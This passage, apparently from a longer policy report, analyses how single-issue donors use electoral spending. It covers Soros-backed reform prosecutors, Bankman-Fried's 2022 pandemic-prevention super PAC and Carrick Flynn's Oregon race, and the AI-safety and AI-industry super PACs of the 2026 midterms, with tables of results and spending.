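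These results describe borderline defendants, not persistent thieves whom almost any prosecutor would charge. The main comparison follows people who were arrested, so it also can't detect a loss of deterrence among the wider public. If people start shoplifting because they hear that the district attorney won't prosecute, the comparison will miss most of the harm.

Comparisons between counties can detect that wider effect, but their results conflict. A 2022 version of the work by Agan and colleagues covered 35 places that elected reform prosecutors at different times. It compared crime in those that already had one with crime in those that had yet to elect one, and found no significant effect.

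*When Do Outcome Driven Treatments Break Parallel Trends?* (2022) examines a possible flaw in that design. If voters elect reformers only when crime is low, places that elect them later will tend to have low crime in the years before they do, making the early adopters look worse by comparison. This would exaggerate any harm from reform, so it cannot explain why the study found none. If voters instead turned to reformers when crime was high, the study could understate any harm.

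*Do progressive prosecutors increase crime?* (Petersen, Mitchell and Yan, 2024) compared the 100 largest counties from 2000 to 2020. After a progressive prosecutor took office, property crime was about 7% higher than it would otherwise have been, while violent crime was generally no higher. Crime was falling under both kinds of prosecutor, so the difference in property crime mostly reflects a smaller decline. The researchers had to decide for themselves which prosecutors counted as progressive, and their data end in the first year of the pandemic.

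*Between Violent Crime and Progressive Prosecution in the United States*, from Toronto's Global Justice Lab, extends the evidence on violence to 2023. It finds no sign, across hundreds of cities and counties, that prosecutors of any type caused the rise in homicide.

On this evidence, reform prosecutors probably did not cause the rise in killings that began in 2020, but they may have increased theft somewhat. California's Proposition 47, which reduced penalties for minor theft, seems to have had a similar effect. Many voters also see the signs of theft themselves, such as broken car windows and locked shop displays.

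### Soros and his critics

In *Why I Support Reform Prosecutors* (Wall Street Journal, 2022), Soros defended his spending. He argued that people cooperate with a justice system they trust, so fairness and safety reinforce each other. The country was spending $81 billion a year to keep around two million people locked up, and he thought more of that effort should go into prevention, such as mental-health care and jobs for young people. He cited the study of 35 places and blamed the recent rise in crime on the pandemic, less active policing and gun trafficking. He also said he had given openly and did not intend to stop.

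He concluded, "Judging by the results, the public likes what it's hearing," but San Francisco had recalled its reform district attorney less than two months earlier. Election wins are also poor evidence that voters like a policy if turnout was low and one side did most of the advertising.

Hogan agrees with Soros that prosecutors are powerful and that their elections are cheap to win, but thinks he was badly wrong about safety. He argues that murders were rising in cities with progressive prosecutors even before the pandemic, and that most of the additional victims were black, the people reform was supposed to help. Smith and Stimson, of the conservative Heritage Foundation, make the same argument and say that genuine reformers had already created drug courts and other alternatives to prison. The critics are right that black people suffered most from the violence. But murder also rose sharply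 in places with traditional prosecutors, and the county comparisons do not support the claim that progressive prosecutors caused the increase.

A different objection concerns legitimacy. In *Legitimacy Matters*, Fleming supports ending mass imprisonment but considers Soros's money almost decisive in Democratic primaries for district attorney. He worries that prosecutors who win this way may alienate their communities and slow reform, and he would prefer public funding of campaigns. Sartoris had similar doubts about her own victory in Maine, telling the Washington Post that the advertising had made her feel like a child with a toy steering wheel.

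### Recalls and defeats

San Francisco voters recalled District Attorney Chesa Boudin in June 2022, during his first term. Soros's representatives denied that Boudin was one of Soros's candidates, but his defeat hurt the whole reform movement. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says he lost despite broad support for his policies.

Gascón and Pamela Price, the prosecutor in the county that includes Oakland, lost in November 2024, the same day Californians voted for tougher penalties in Proposition 36. Soros had put $4.7 million into Gascón's 2020 campaign and other big donors about $6 million, according to the Law Enforcement Legal Defense Fund. Split Ticket's *Who Is Voting For Reform Prosecutors?* (2025) reports that Gascón's major donors had abandoned him by 2024.

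But 2024 was not a rout. The table adds Boudin's recall and Krasner's 2025 primary to the main races that Split Ticket examined:

| Reform candidate | Place and year | Result | Approximate margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chesa Boudin | San Francisco, 2022 | Recalled | 10 |
| Pamela Price | Alameda County, California, 2024 | Recalled | 25 |
| George Gascón | Los Angeles County, 2024 | Lost | 20 |
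| Andrew Warren | Tampa area, 2024 | Lost | 5 |
| Sean Teare | Houston area, 2024 | Won | 2 |
| Monique Worrell | Orlando area, 2024 | Won | 15 |
| Karen McDonald | Oakland County, Michigan, 2024 | Won | 16 |
| José Garza | Austin area, 2024 | Won | 35 |
| Larry Krasner | Philadelphia, 2025 | Won primary | 29 |

Rafael Mangual of the conservative Manhattan Institute told The Marshall Project (2024) that voters had gone along with progressive policies until the results affected them. That explanation fits California better than Texas, where Garza won easily even though Elon Musk had given his opponent substantial financial support. In California, Price also had problems unrelated to her policies, including allegations that she gave jobs to people she knew.

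Some reformers lost their jobs without losing an election. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, suspended Warren in 2022 over his positions on abortion and transgender medical care, and suspended Worrell in 2023, partly over charging decisions that avoided mandatory minimum sentences, according to ABA Journal's *One of 2 prosecutors ousted by DeSantis wins election*. Worrell later won her post back in an election. In 2023 Georgia created a commission that can remove prosecutors, and Texas made it possible to remove a district attorney who refuses to prosecute a whole class of crimes. These laws limit the discretion that made the office attractive to Soros, and donors can't repeal them by winning another local race.

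Opponents also used Soros's name to attack candidates. In 2018 an opponent's website used his picture against a candidate in San Diego, according to The Marshall Project's *Prosecutor Elections Now a Front Line in the Justice Wars* (2018). In 2023 Donald Trump used Bragg's connection to Soros to attack Bragg, who was about to charge Trump with a crime. Sartoris bought a radio advertisement to distance herself from the committee that was helping her. In 2025 the Justice Department told prosecutors to consider possible charges against Soros's Open Society Foundations, according to a New York Times report cited by The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Giving openly makes it easier for voters to judge the spending, but it also makes it easier for opponents to portray a national donor as a villain in local races.

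### Did the policy have defenders?

Voters' concern about crime was not always enough to defeat a reform prosecutor. Krasner won the 2021 primary with about two-thirds of the vote, in a year when Philadelphia recorded more murders than ever before.

In 2025 Krasner's opponent, Patrick Dugan, had more money and the help of a super PAC funded by building unions and property developers. But leaders of the city's main black political organisations, who often oppose one another in primaries, united behind Krasner. He won 78% of the vote in mostly black wards, 56% in mostly Latino wards and 52% in mostly white ones, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Larry Krasner won Philadelphia's district attorney primary* (2025). The Working Families Party spent just $80,000 on getting his supporters to vote.

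It also helped that murders had fallen sharply by then, Dugan was not well known, and Krasner presented himself as Trump's main antagonist in a heavily Democratic city. Krasner beat Dugan again in November, when Dugan ran as a Republican, and became the second Philadelphia district attorney in nearly a century to win more than two terms, according to Axios' *How Larry Krasner won third term as Philadelphia's progressive prosecutor* (2025).

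Gascón had no comparable base in 2024. Split Ticket found that he kept the support of white progressives in central and western Los Angeles and only narrowly won black voters, while Latino and Asian areas turned against him. It concluded that a reformer there needs solid support from white progressives and at least one minority group. Price had quarrelled with local organisers as well as the press.

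Winning low-profile races left some of these policies vulnerable, because candidates could take office without first gathering the allies they needed to keep it. The backers of Oregon's drug measure had made the same mistake. But Gascón's first race was expensive and prominent, and he still lost the next one, while Krasner began with a small share of a tiny electorate and stayed in office. Gaining local allies while in office seems to have mattered more than the prominence of the first election. Soros's advertising committees could introduce a candidate in a few weeks, but they were poorly suited to building those relationships.

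The 2026 results were better for reformers, though they provide little evidence about Soros's strategy. In North Carolina, Jim O'Neill, a Republican who had fought efforts to review old convictions, lost by nearly nine points to Amara Hunter, a former public defender. His county leans Democratic, and Biba (2026), in *North Carolinians Oust a Longtime Prosecutor Known for Fighting Innocence Claims*, attributes much of the result to a statewide Democratic wave. Two years after Gascón's defeat, Marissa Roy, backed by the Democratic Socialists of America, was elected Los Angeles city attorney, an office that prosecutes misdemeanours (Cramer 2026, *Roy wins LA city attorney's race*).

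In San Antonio, District Attorney Joe Gonzales retired after two terms. Soros had put nearly $1.5 million into his first campaign, in 2018. *Democrats hold Bexar County's DA office, but Luz Elena Chapa vows change* (Medel 2026) reports that Chapa, another Democrat, won the seat and has promised major changes to the office. She can make many of them without approval from the legislature or the voters.

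## Pandemic prevention: the 2022 congressional primaries

George Soros's committees had helped little-known candidates for district attorney win low-turnout Democratic primaries. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried tried something similar in US House primaries, hoping to elect members who would champion pandemic prevention. His super PAC, Protect Our Future, spent nearly half its money on one race in Oregon, where its candidate, Carrick Flynn, lost by two to one.

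Of the earlier campaigns, this one is closest to AI safety in its donors and reasoning. Many effective altruists considered engineered pandemics and advanced AI two of the gravest and most neglected threats to humanity, and Flynn had worked on both. He had co-founded GovAI, an AI governance research group, and written about superintelligent AI with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid*, a supporter's post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

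### Thirty billion dollars and no constituency

In 2021 the White House asked Congress for $30 billion to prepare for future pandemics. Guarding Against Pandemics, an advocacy group that Bankman-Fried helped fund and his younger brother Gabe ran, lobbied for the full amount. As Democrats tried to fit many priorities into a $3.5 trillion bill, the sum looked likely to shrink to as little as $5 billion. Gabe Bankman-Fried pressed Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, on the funding, according to The Hill's *Schumer pressed on pandemic preparedness funding in meeting with advocate*.

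Supporters called the plan "overwhelmingly popular with voters" in a statement carried by Common Dreams (2021). But The American Prospect pointed out that pandemic prevention had no organised constituency. Some experts told the magazine that this might be an advantage, because the plan's $30 billion was less than 1% of the bill and might pass unnoticed.

The climate law that Congress passed in August 2022 grew out of the same bill but left out the $30 billion for pandemic prevention. By one second-hand account, a former senior Biden official said the White House couldn't fight effectively for the money because representatives' constituents weren't demanding it. Culpepper's work on quiet politics suggests that specialists can do well when nobody has organised against them. But in a bill with a spending limit, pandemic prevention competes with every other programme for money, and most of those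 programmes have voters or lobbyists behind them.

Healio's *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic* (2024) reports that the administration tried again in its 2024 budget, requesting $20 billion over five years. Congress did not provide that either. It did pass a cheaper proposal, the PREVENT Pandemics Act, as part of a year-end spending law in December 2022. The act created a White House office for pandemic preparedness. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Guarding Against Pandemics* lists the act among the bills the group worked on, though that does not show that its lobbying made any difference.

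### The plan for the House

Protect Our Future started in January 2022. By the end of June it had raised $28 million, $23 million of it from Bankman-Fried, according to FactCheck.org's *Protect Our Future PAC* (2022). A spokesman said its ultimate goal was for its candidates to advance federal funding and policies to prevent pandemics. It sensibly spent only in Democratic primaries, where money probably sways more voters than in general elections.

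Guarding Against Pandemics endorsed candidates, and the super PAC Protect Our Future considered those endorsements when deciding where to spend. Sydney Kamlager, a state senator in Los Angeles, described the endorsement process in the Los Angeles Times' *Disgraced crypto exec Sam Bankman-Fried spent big in two SoCal Congress races* (2022). She answered six yes-or-no questions about pandemic preparedness and sat for a video interview. Protect Our Future then spent $500,000 on her race. She said she hadn't known that Bankman-Fried was connected to the group that endorsed her.

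A candidate could pass that test without caring much about pandemics, but Flynn's supporters expected him to put the issue first once in office.

### Oregon's 6th district

Oregon had gained a House seat, and nine Democrats ran for it. Flynn, 35, had grown up in the area, worked abroad and at Georgetown University, and moved back in 2020. He had never held office. Andrea Salinas, one of his opponents, was in her third term in the state legislature.

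ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures* shows that the super PAC spent $10.45 million to support Flynn and $0.94 million to attack Salinas. Protect Our Future also paid for an $846,000 campaign by a second super PAC, Justice Unites Us. House Majority PAC, the House Democratic leadership's super PAC, added nearly $1 million, bringing the total to about $13.2 million. *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn*, another Forum post, puts outside spending for Salinas at $1.7 million.

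Salinas won 26,101 votes (37%) and Flynn 13,052 (18%), according to the state's *May 17, 2022, Primary Election Abstract of Votes* (2022). Outside groups spent about $1,000 for each vote Flynn received and $65 for each vote Salinas received. By comparison, Tom Steyer spent about $110 per vote in California's 2026 primary for governor.

Advertising probably won Flynn most of his votes, because he began with so little support. $1,000 may therefore be close to the real cost of persuading one voter. The money lifted an unknown candidate above seven others, including a state legislator and a former county commissioner. But one poll before the vote had Salinas ahead by only 18% to 14%. She then gained 19 points and he gained four, so late deciders overwhelmingly chose someone else.

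### Why Flynn lost

Flynn had few supporters in the district before the money arrived. In a reply to the post on lessons from his campaign, a local Democratic organiser counted fewer than ten contributions from Oregonians outside his family, compared with more than 750 for Salinas. He had voted in only two of the previous 30 elections, partly because he had been living overseas. The organiser said that viewers often saw three of his advertisements in an hour and still couldn't tell what he had done. His website credited him with directing a billion dollars to health programmes, and voters asked her how he had done it.

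She also thought voters wanted more from a representative than pandemic preparedness. Salinas had a record on health care, guns, schools and the environment. Flynn promised to defend reproductive rights but did not explain how.

The spending soon became the main story of the race. Willamette Week's *Cryptocurrency Billionaire’s Political Action Committee Spends Early and Big* (2022) reported that in February a rival's campaign manager was already attacking "a tax-dodging billionaire in the Bahamas". By late April, no other congressional candidate in the country had attracted half as much outside money, according to OPB's *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon’s new congressional district* (2022). Grisales reported for NPR that Flynn had joked on a podcast about a picture of himself as the Manchurian Candidate, a politician under someone else's control. In the same poll, 26% of voters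 viewed Flynn unfavourably, while 7% viewed Salinas that way.

Flynn seems to have had little interest in cryptocurrency, and his campaign said he had never met or spoken to Bankman-Fried. But voters had reason to wonder what Bankman-Fried wanted. He was lobbying Congress to put crypto markets under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a smaller and less aggressive regulator than the Securities and Exchange Commission. He also gave $2 million to a committee that passed money to a pro-crypto super PAC, Web3 Forward. That super PAC supported Kamlager and attacked a rival of Robert Garcia, another candidate backed by Protect Our Future. Bankman-Fried said that most of his political giving was for pandemic prevention.

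Hidden donations made the suspicion worse. Justice Unites Us said its mission was to support Asian Americans in politics, but its only spending at that point was for Flynn, who is white. The group started late enough that it did not have to name its donor until after the primary, and its filing then named the wrong donor. According to Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn* (2022), the group corrected the filing after the newspaper contacted the supposed donor, and blamed the error on a typo.

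House Majority PAC's involvement also drew objections from other Democrats, because the group normally spends against Republicans. No Latino had ever represented Oregon in Congress, and Salinas's father was a Mexican immigrant. CHC BOLD PAC (2022), the campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, supported Salinas and accused the party's leaders of spending against one of the most qualified Latinas running that year. Salinas and five other candidates issued a joint protest, according to The Hill's *Democrats rebel against leadership super PAC in expensive Oregon primary*.

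After the primary, filings showed that Bankman-Fried had given House Majority PAC $6 million on 4 April, a week before its support for Flynn became public. Monahan (2022), in *Nancy Pelosi’s House Majority PAC Received $6 Million From Crypto Billionaire*, attributes that support to the gift. The timing makes this likely but does not prove it, and the group said it backed Flynn because it considered him a strong candidate. Its nearly $1 million in spending helped Flynn little and drew him into a conflict with Latino Democrats. BOLD PAC spent about the same amount supporting Salinas.

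### What his supporters concluded

The Forum post on lessons from the campaign argued that Flynn had finished second despite problems that a future candidate could avoid by holding local office first, making local friends and voting in every election. It also offered a guess that more than 30% of American effective altruists could have at least a 20% chance of reaching Congress if they prepared properly. The advice about preparation is good, but there is almost no evidence for the guess. Flynn won half as many votes as Salinas even with about seven times as much outside money.

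The writer also doubted that the amount of money had been the problem. Bankman-Fried's other candidates faced the same attacks over crypto and mostly won, and voters might not react very differently to $2 million and $10 million. Flynn had both the most money and the least experience of the group, so his defeat doesn't show which of the two was the cause. But his race became national news because of the size of the spending, which suggests that the amount did matter.

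*Early spending research and Carrick Flynn* reached the opposite view, that a candidate needs "a little seed money", not "a tsunami of cash". It drew on a 2017 study by Adam Bonica, who found that candidates who raise the most early money usually win contested primaries. Bonica's results implied that Flynn, given his share of the money, had roughly an 85% chance of winning. The prediction probably failed because early donations partly reflect how many people already like a candidate, and one billionaire's cheque does not. By mid-April, about 80% of Salinas's itemised donations had come from within Oregon, compared with 2.5% of Flynn's.

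Individual effective altruists also made smaller donations to Flynn's campaign, which Stein-Perlman (2022), in *Choosing causes re Flynn for Oregon*, estimated at about $900,000 in total. He complained that people had discussed the value of a victory but hardly asked how much a donation would raise the chance of one. In the comments, he guessed that each extra dollar raised Flynn's chance of winning by one in 500 million. At that rate, $900,000 would have raised it by about 0.2 percentage points.

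If electing Flynn would have raised the $30 billion's chance of passing by one percentage point, then on Stein-Perlman's guess the donations bought $540,000 of expected federal spending, less than the amount donated. At ten percentage points, they bought $5.4 million. Nobody knew which figure was closer, though ten points seems far too high for a new member of a 435-seat chamber. Other commenters replied that direct campaign donations are worth more than super PAC money because they pay for staff and cheaper advertising.

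The local organiser thought the donors should have approached Salinas instead. Protect Our Future attacked her in late advertisements that described a $250 contribution from a drug company as financing her campaign, according to the organiser's comment on the Forum. Salinas was elected to Congress and still serves there. Everytown had made a similar mistake in opposing Thom Tillis, although it had much better reason to expect that his opponent would help its cause.

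Some donors did change how they chose candidates. The blogger jefftk, who had given to Flynn, concluded in *Coming Around To Political Donations* (2026) that it was very important to check early whether voters liked a candidate, and that having won local office before was a good sign. He applied this test before giving to Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for Congress in 2026.

### Fifteen wins out of eighteen

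Protect Our Future supported 18 candidates, and 15 of them won their primaries, a win rate of 83%. (California's primaries send the top two candidates to the general election, and both of the super PAC's candidates there came first.)

| Candidate | Type of race | Spent in support | Primary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrick Flynn, Oregon | Open seat | $10.5 million | Lost |
| Lucy McBath, Georgia | Against another sitting member | $1.9 million | Won |
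| Jasmine Crockett, Texas | Open seat | $1.4 million | Won |
| Adam Hollier, Michigan | Open seat | $1.1 million | Lost |
| Valerie Foushee, North Carolina | Open seat | $1.0 million | Won |
| Shontel Brown, Ohio | Incumbent | $1.0 million | Won |
| Robert Garcia, California | Open seat | $1.0 million | Won |
| Morgan McGarvey, Kentucky | Open seat | $1.0 million | Won |
| Maxwell Frost, Florida | Open seat | $1.0 million | Won |
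| Nine others | Mostly open seats | $3.4 million | Eight won |

The win rate is much lower when races are weighted by spending. The three races that the super PAC lost took 54% of the money, counting what it spent on attacking Salinas.

Many of the winners needed little help. McBath and Brown each won by more than 30 points, and Jesús García of Illinois had no primary opponent. Several also had other national backers, so two groups with unrelated causes could claim the same victories. *By the numbers* (2022), from the pro-Israel group DMFI PAC, lists Brown, Foushee, Garcia, Kamlager and McGarvey among the candidates the group helped, and reports that the group won more than 85% of its primaries.

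If the money decided any seat, it was probably Frost's. He was 25 and had never held office, and he won a crowded primary by about ten points. But the Congressional Progressive Caucus's political action committee also paid for independent spending to support him (CPC PAC, 2022).

Thirteen of the 18 seats (72%) were safe, meaning that in November Democrats won them by more than ten points or faced no Republican. Targeting safe seats was a strength of the plan, because a primary winner in such a seat can expect to stay in Congress for years. Of the other five seats, Democrats won Oregon's 6th and one in Florida by smaller margins and lost all three in New York. Thirteen of Protect Our Future's candidates entered or returned to Congress in January 2023. Republicans had won the House, so all thirteen were in the minority, and the super PAC, which had supported only Democrats, had no allies among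 the people who decided which bills got a vote.

### When the donor failed

FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, three days after the midterms. The staff of its charitable Future Fund, which also supported AI-safety research, had resigned the day before. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reports that they wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. Bankman-Fried had put tens of millions of dollars into pandemic preparedness, and Devex's *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development* reports that many of those projects lost their funding overnight. His brother was no longer running Guarding Against Pandemics.

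In December 2022 federal prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried with fraud and with breaking campaign finance law by making donations in other people's names. They later dropped the campaign finance charge because the Bahamas had not agreed to extradite him for it, but they still argued that he had used more than $100 million of customers' money for political contributions. A jury convicted him of fraud and other crimes in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Two FTX executives pleaded guilty to conspiring to make illegal political donations. One of them, Nishad Singh, had given Protect Our Future $1 million.

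FTX's new managers asked politicians and political committees to return what they had received, and warned that giving the money to charity instead would not protect them from a lawsuit. Candidates like Kamlager had nothing to return, because the super PAC had paid broadcasters and printers directly, but they still had to explain the connection. Kamlager told the Los Angeles Times that someone's support for her didn't mean that she supported them. She had no obligation to work on pandemic prevention, and said her priorities would be criminal justice, housing and generational wealth.

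Few people outside FTX could have known about the fraud in early 2022, but the filings showed that one man supplied more than 80% of Protect Our Future's money and had business before Congress. Pandemic prevention lost him as a donor six months after he talked of spending $1 billion on the 2024 elections. By contrast, Everytown could have continued on a smaller scale without Michael Bloomberg, and no single foundation paid for the Civil Marriage Collaborative.

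## AI safety: the 2026 midterms

Donors worried about advanced AI spent about twice as much on the 2026 congressional elections as Sam Bankman-Fried's super PAC had spent in 2022. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) puts independent spending by super PACs that favour stricter AI rules at $44.4 million by 6 November, compared with $27.9 million by pro-industry super PACs. Despite spending more, the groups favouring stricter rules lost their most expensive race, and most of their other results followed the national swing to the Democrats.

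### Who paid

Much of the safety money passed through Public First, a network built around a 501(c)(4) called Public First Action. Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded it in 2025. It favors more disclosure by leading AI developers about their systems and controls on exports of advanced AI chips, according to the encyclopedia entry *Public First Action*. Its super PACs include Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. A third, also called Public First, mainly raises money for the others.

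Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while governments made AI policy (NPR, carried by WYSU, 2026). By November the company had given $40 million, by Gage's count. But Sledge reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that Anthropic barred the group from spending the company's money on elections.

That condition may matter less than it seems, because a non-profit that receives $20 million for public education can put more of its other donors' money into super PACs. How much Anthropic's gift helped candidates in this way depends on what Public First Action would otherwise have spent on education, which outsiders can't know.

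Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic's February gift was a quarter of that, and most of the other donors are anonymous. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that the non-profit had supplied $15.4 million of the $20.7 million that Jobs and Democracy had raised by the end of September.

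Transformer, a publication about the politics of AI, criticised this secrecy in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. It accepted that hiding a donor is very different from hiding the dangers of an AI system, but argued that in both cases disclosure rules let outsiders check what an organisation is doing.

The super PAC Public First had raised $4.9 million by the end of September, at least $3.1 million of it from five people at Anthropic, according to filings collected by Transformer. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave $1 million, and his colleague Peter Lofgren gave $999,900. Jan Leike, a safety researcher, gave $400,000. Michael Cohen of the University of California gave $500,000, and Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind gave $250,000.

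Other donors worked outside the network. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) describes Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community. He gave to politicians in both parties because he feared the industry's money would scare candidates into silence. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, funded a super PAC called You Can Push Back.

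Guardrails Alliance had raised $11.7 million for its super PAC and non-profit by mid-October, and Gage lists AI-industry employees and two unions of teachers and professors among its backers. She classifies it as populist because it is more concerned with who controls AI than with the technology itself. The group tries to make the industry's money a liability for any politician who accepts it.

Eliosoff and Cohen most resemble the single-issue donors in the earlier cases, since neither has an obvious financial interest in AI law. Guardrails Alliance looks more like a labour campaign. Anthropic's gifts are corporate political spending, even if its executives believe in the cause. Stricter rules would cost the company money but might cost smaller rivals more.

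Anthropic's employees are the hardest donors to classify. They gave their own money, and some had chosen to work on AI safety, but their income depends on a company that the law would regulate. Public First is also vulnerable because it relies on their giving. It has many more donors than Protect Our Future, which depended on one man, but a good number of them would have less to give if Anthropic did badly.

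### Reconciling the totals

| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $44.4 million | Independent spending by super PACs favouring stricter rules, up to 6 November |
| $48 million | Spending by AI safety groups and individual donors, reported in mid-October |
| Over $63 million | Public First's own figure for the election cycle |
| $72.3 million | Independent spending by AI super PACs on both sides, up to 6 November |
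| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on both sides, from a different tracker |
| Over $180 million | Gifts from AI developers and a few executives and investors to groups on both sides |

Curi's $48 million includes donations by individual researchers, which the $44.4 million leaves out. Otherwise the two figures overlap heavily, so adding them would count much of the money twice. Curi also counts Guardrails Alliance, for which she gives only the amount raised.

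Public First's $63 million is more than the combined independent spending of all the safety super PACs, so it must include other money. This is most likely the non-profit's spending on issue advertising and lobbying, or money the network had raised but not yet spent on candidates.

*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the $79 million covers 68 House and Senate seats, citing Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. That total includes spending by both sides, not just safety groups. The $72.3 million figure probably differs because the two trackers include different committees. *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (Semblen, 2026) counts $3.69 billion in outside spending on congressional races, so either figure is about 2% of the total.

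### Leading the Future and the crypto model

The industry's main network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with plans to spend $100 million, according to Fortune (2025). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, jointly gave another $25 million. The network supports light regulation and a single national standard that would override state AI laws.

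By April 2026, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Its super PACs have reported $75.1 million, according to White's newsletter, Citation Needed. Some of the difference may be pledges or money held by its non-profit, Build American AI.

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and shares a strategist with it. Fairshake raised a very large sum, used some of it to punish the industry's opponents, and spent smaller sums supporting friendly candidates in both parties. In 2024 it spent heavily against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who had criticized cryptocurrency, and it claimed credit almost immediately after he lost.

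Fairshake also advertised a 91% win rate for 2024, and after the 2026 elections a spokesman claimed 86 wins from 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 of the 2026 races where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and that about half of its $154.5 million backed losing candidates. Brown returned to the Senate even though the industry spent $64 million to stop him.

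A high win rate can still scare legislators into dropping a bill, but only as long as they believe the money decides elections. Brown's return gives them reason to doubt that.

Leading the Future also adopted Fairshake's habit of advertising on subjects other than its own issue. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. The network's Democratic arm praised a candidate in Utah for fighting Donald Trump's movement, while its Republican arm called Chris Gober, a candidate in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". Before Gober's primary, the Republican arm spent about $372,000 showing an advertisement for him that did not explicitly mention AI (Texas Tribune).

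This approach suits an issue that few voters care about, because only politicians need to know why the money was spent. It worked less well for AI, because many voters had begun to dislike the industry and opponents could attack a candidate simply for accepting its help.

Curi reports that Brockman, one of the industry's donors, withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites WIRED's report that Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with more than $20 million unspent.

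### New York's 12th district

Both networks spent most heavily on the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat, which is so safe for the party that the primary winner is effectively elected. One candidate, the state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him.

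Sataua says Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, but Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on him at $21.3 million, which leaves about $13.2 million for Public First. Sataua may be including allied groups, such as Dream NYC, which staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street helped to fund.

Total outside spending passed $40 million, more than in any other House primary of the cycle. On 23 June, Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

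Leading the Future can claim little credit for Bores' defeat. Public First, which backed Bores, outspent it by at least 1.6 to 1. A safety advocate quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noticed that Leading the Future had not celebrated the result, and thought the group knew it was not responsible. The advocate is an ally of Bores and has a motive to say that. But Fairshake had boasted about Brown within hours or days, and Leading the Future, which wanted politicians to fear it, had good reason to do the same.

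Public First's own result was poor. If all its spending on Bores came through Jobs and Democracy, he accounted for between 71% and 81% of that super PAC's $18.5 million. Unlike Carrick Flynn in 2022, Bores had held office and passed a law on AI safety. Flynn's supporters had recommended that kind of preparation, but even with a large budget it was not enough for Bores to win.

Bores's defeat will probably make little difference to votes on AI bills, since Lasher would support much the same laws if he votes as he campaigned. The main benefit of a Bores victory would have been his expertise and commitment. A member who has already drafted an AI law can write better bills and explain them to colleagues, but $13 million is a lot to spend for that benefit.

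Public First had a better reason to take part than Protect Our Future had in Oregon, because the industry had started the fight. If nobody had defended Bores, the author of an AI law, against Leading the Future's attacks, other state legislators might have dropped their own bills. On this argument, the spending was meant to reassure those legislators and could succeed even though Bores lost.

Some later events fit that argument. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, which included the primary, and its organisers attributed the surge to anger at the industry's attacks. Sledge suggests that the race may have pushed the industry to keep a lower profile. But AI was also becoming less popular, which would have given the industry another reason to do so. Nobody has shown that any legislator kept working on an AI bill because Public First had defended Bores.

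Scott Wiener, who wrote California's 2025 law requiring safety disclosures from leading AI developers, won a House seat in San Francisco with Public First's support.

### Public First in November

Ten of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed in the general election reportedly won, or 59%. Gage names nine of the 17. All four Democrats among the nine won: Wiener, Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio and Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania. Of the five Republicans, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won.

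Party alone therefore predicts eight of the nine results. Wiener's seat was certain to stay Democratic. Rutinel, Poindexter and Brooks won Republican-held seats, but Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that day.

The Republicans' defeats show how strong the Democratic wave was. Rhett Marques lost in an Alabama district that had been redrawn in his party's favour (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer lost in Texas, on a map the state's Republicans drew in 2025 to gain seats. Public First had picked viable candidates, several of whom would probably have won in an ordinary year.

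Months before, Public First had spent $960,000 to help Marques win his primary and about $263,000 on Ricketts in his. Both won their nominations, though either might have won without the help. Backing a friendly Republican in the primary for a Republican-leaning seat was a sensible way to gain allies in both parties. The plan failed in Alabama because the seat turned out not to be safe.

Leading the Future's closest races followed the same pattern. The table lists the contests for which Sataua gives vote shares, some of which are based on incomplete counts.

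| Race | AI super PAC spending | Result | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Industry groups: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost | 4.4 |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: about $0.3 million for Pete Ricketts (R) | Won | 6.6 |
| Florida's 25th district | Public First: $0.9 million for Scott Singer (R); Leading the Future: $0.3 million for Jared Moskowitz (D) | Moskowitz won | 5.1 |
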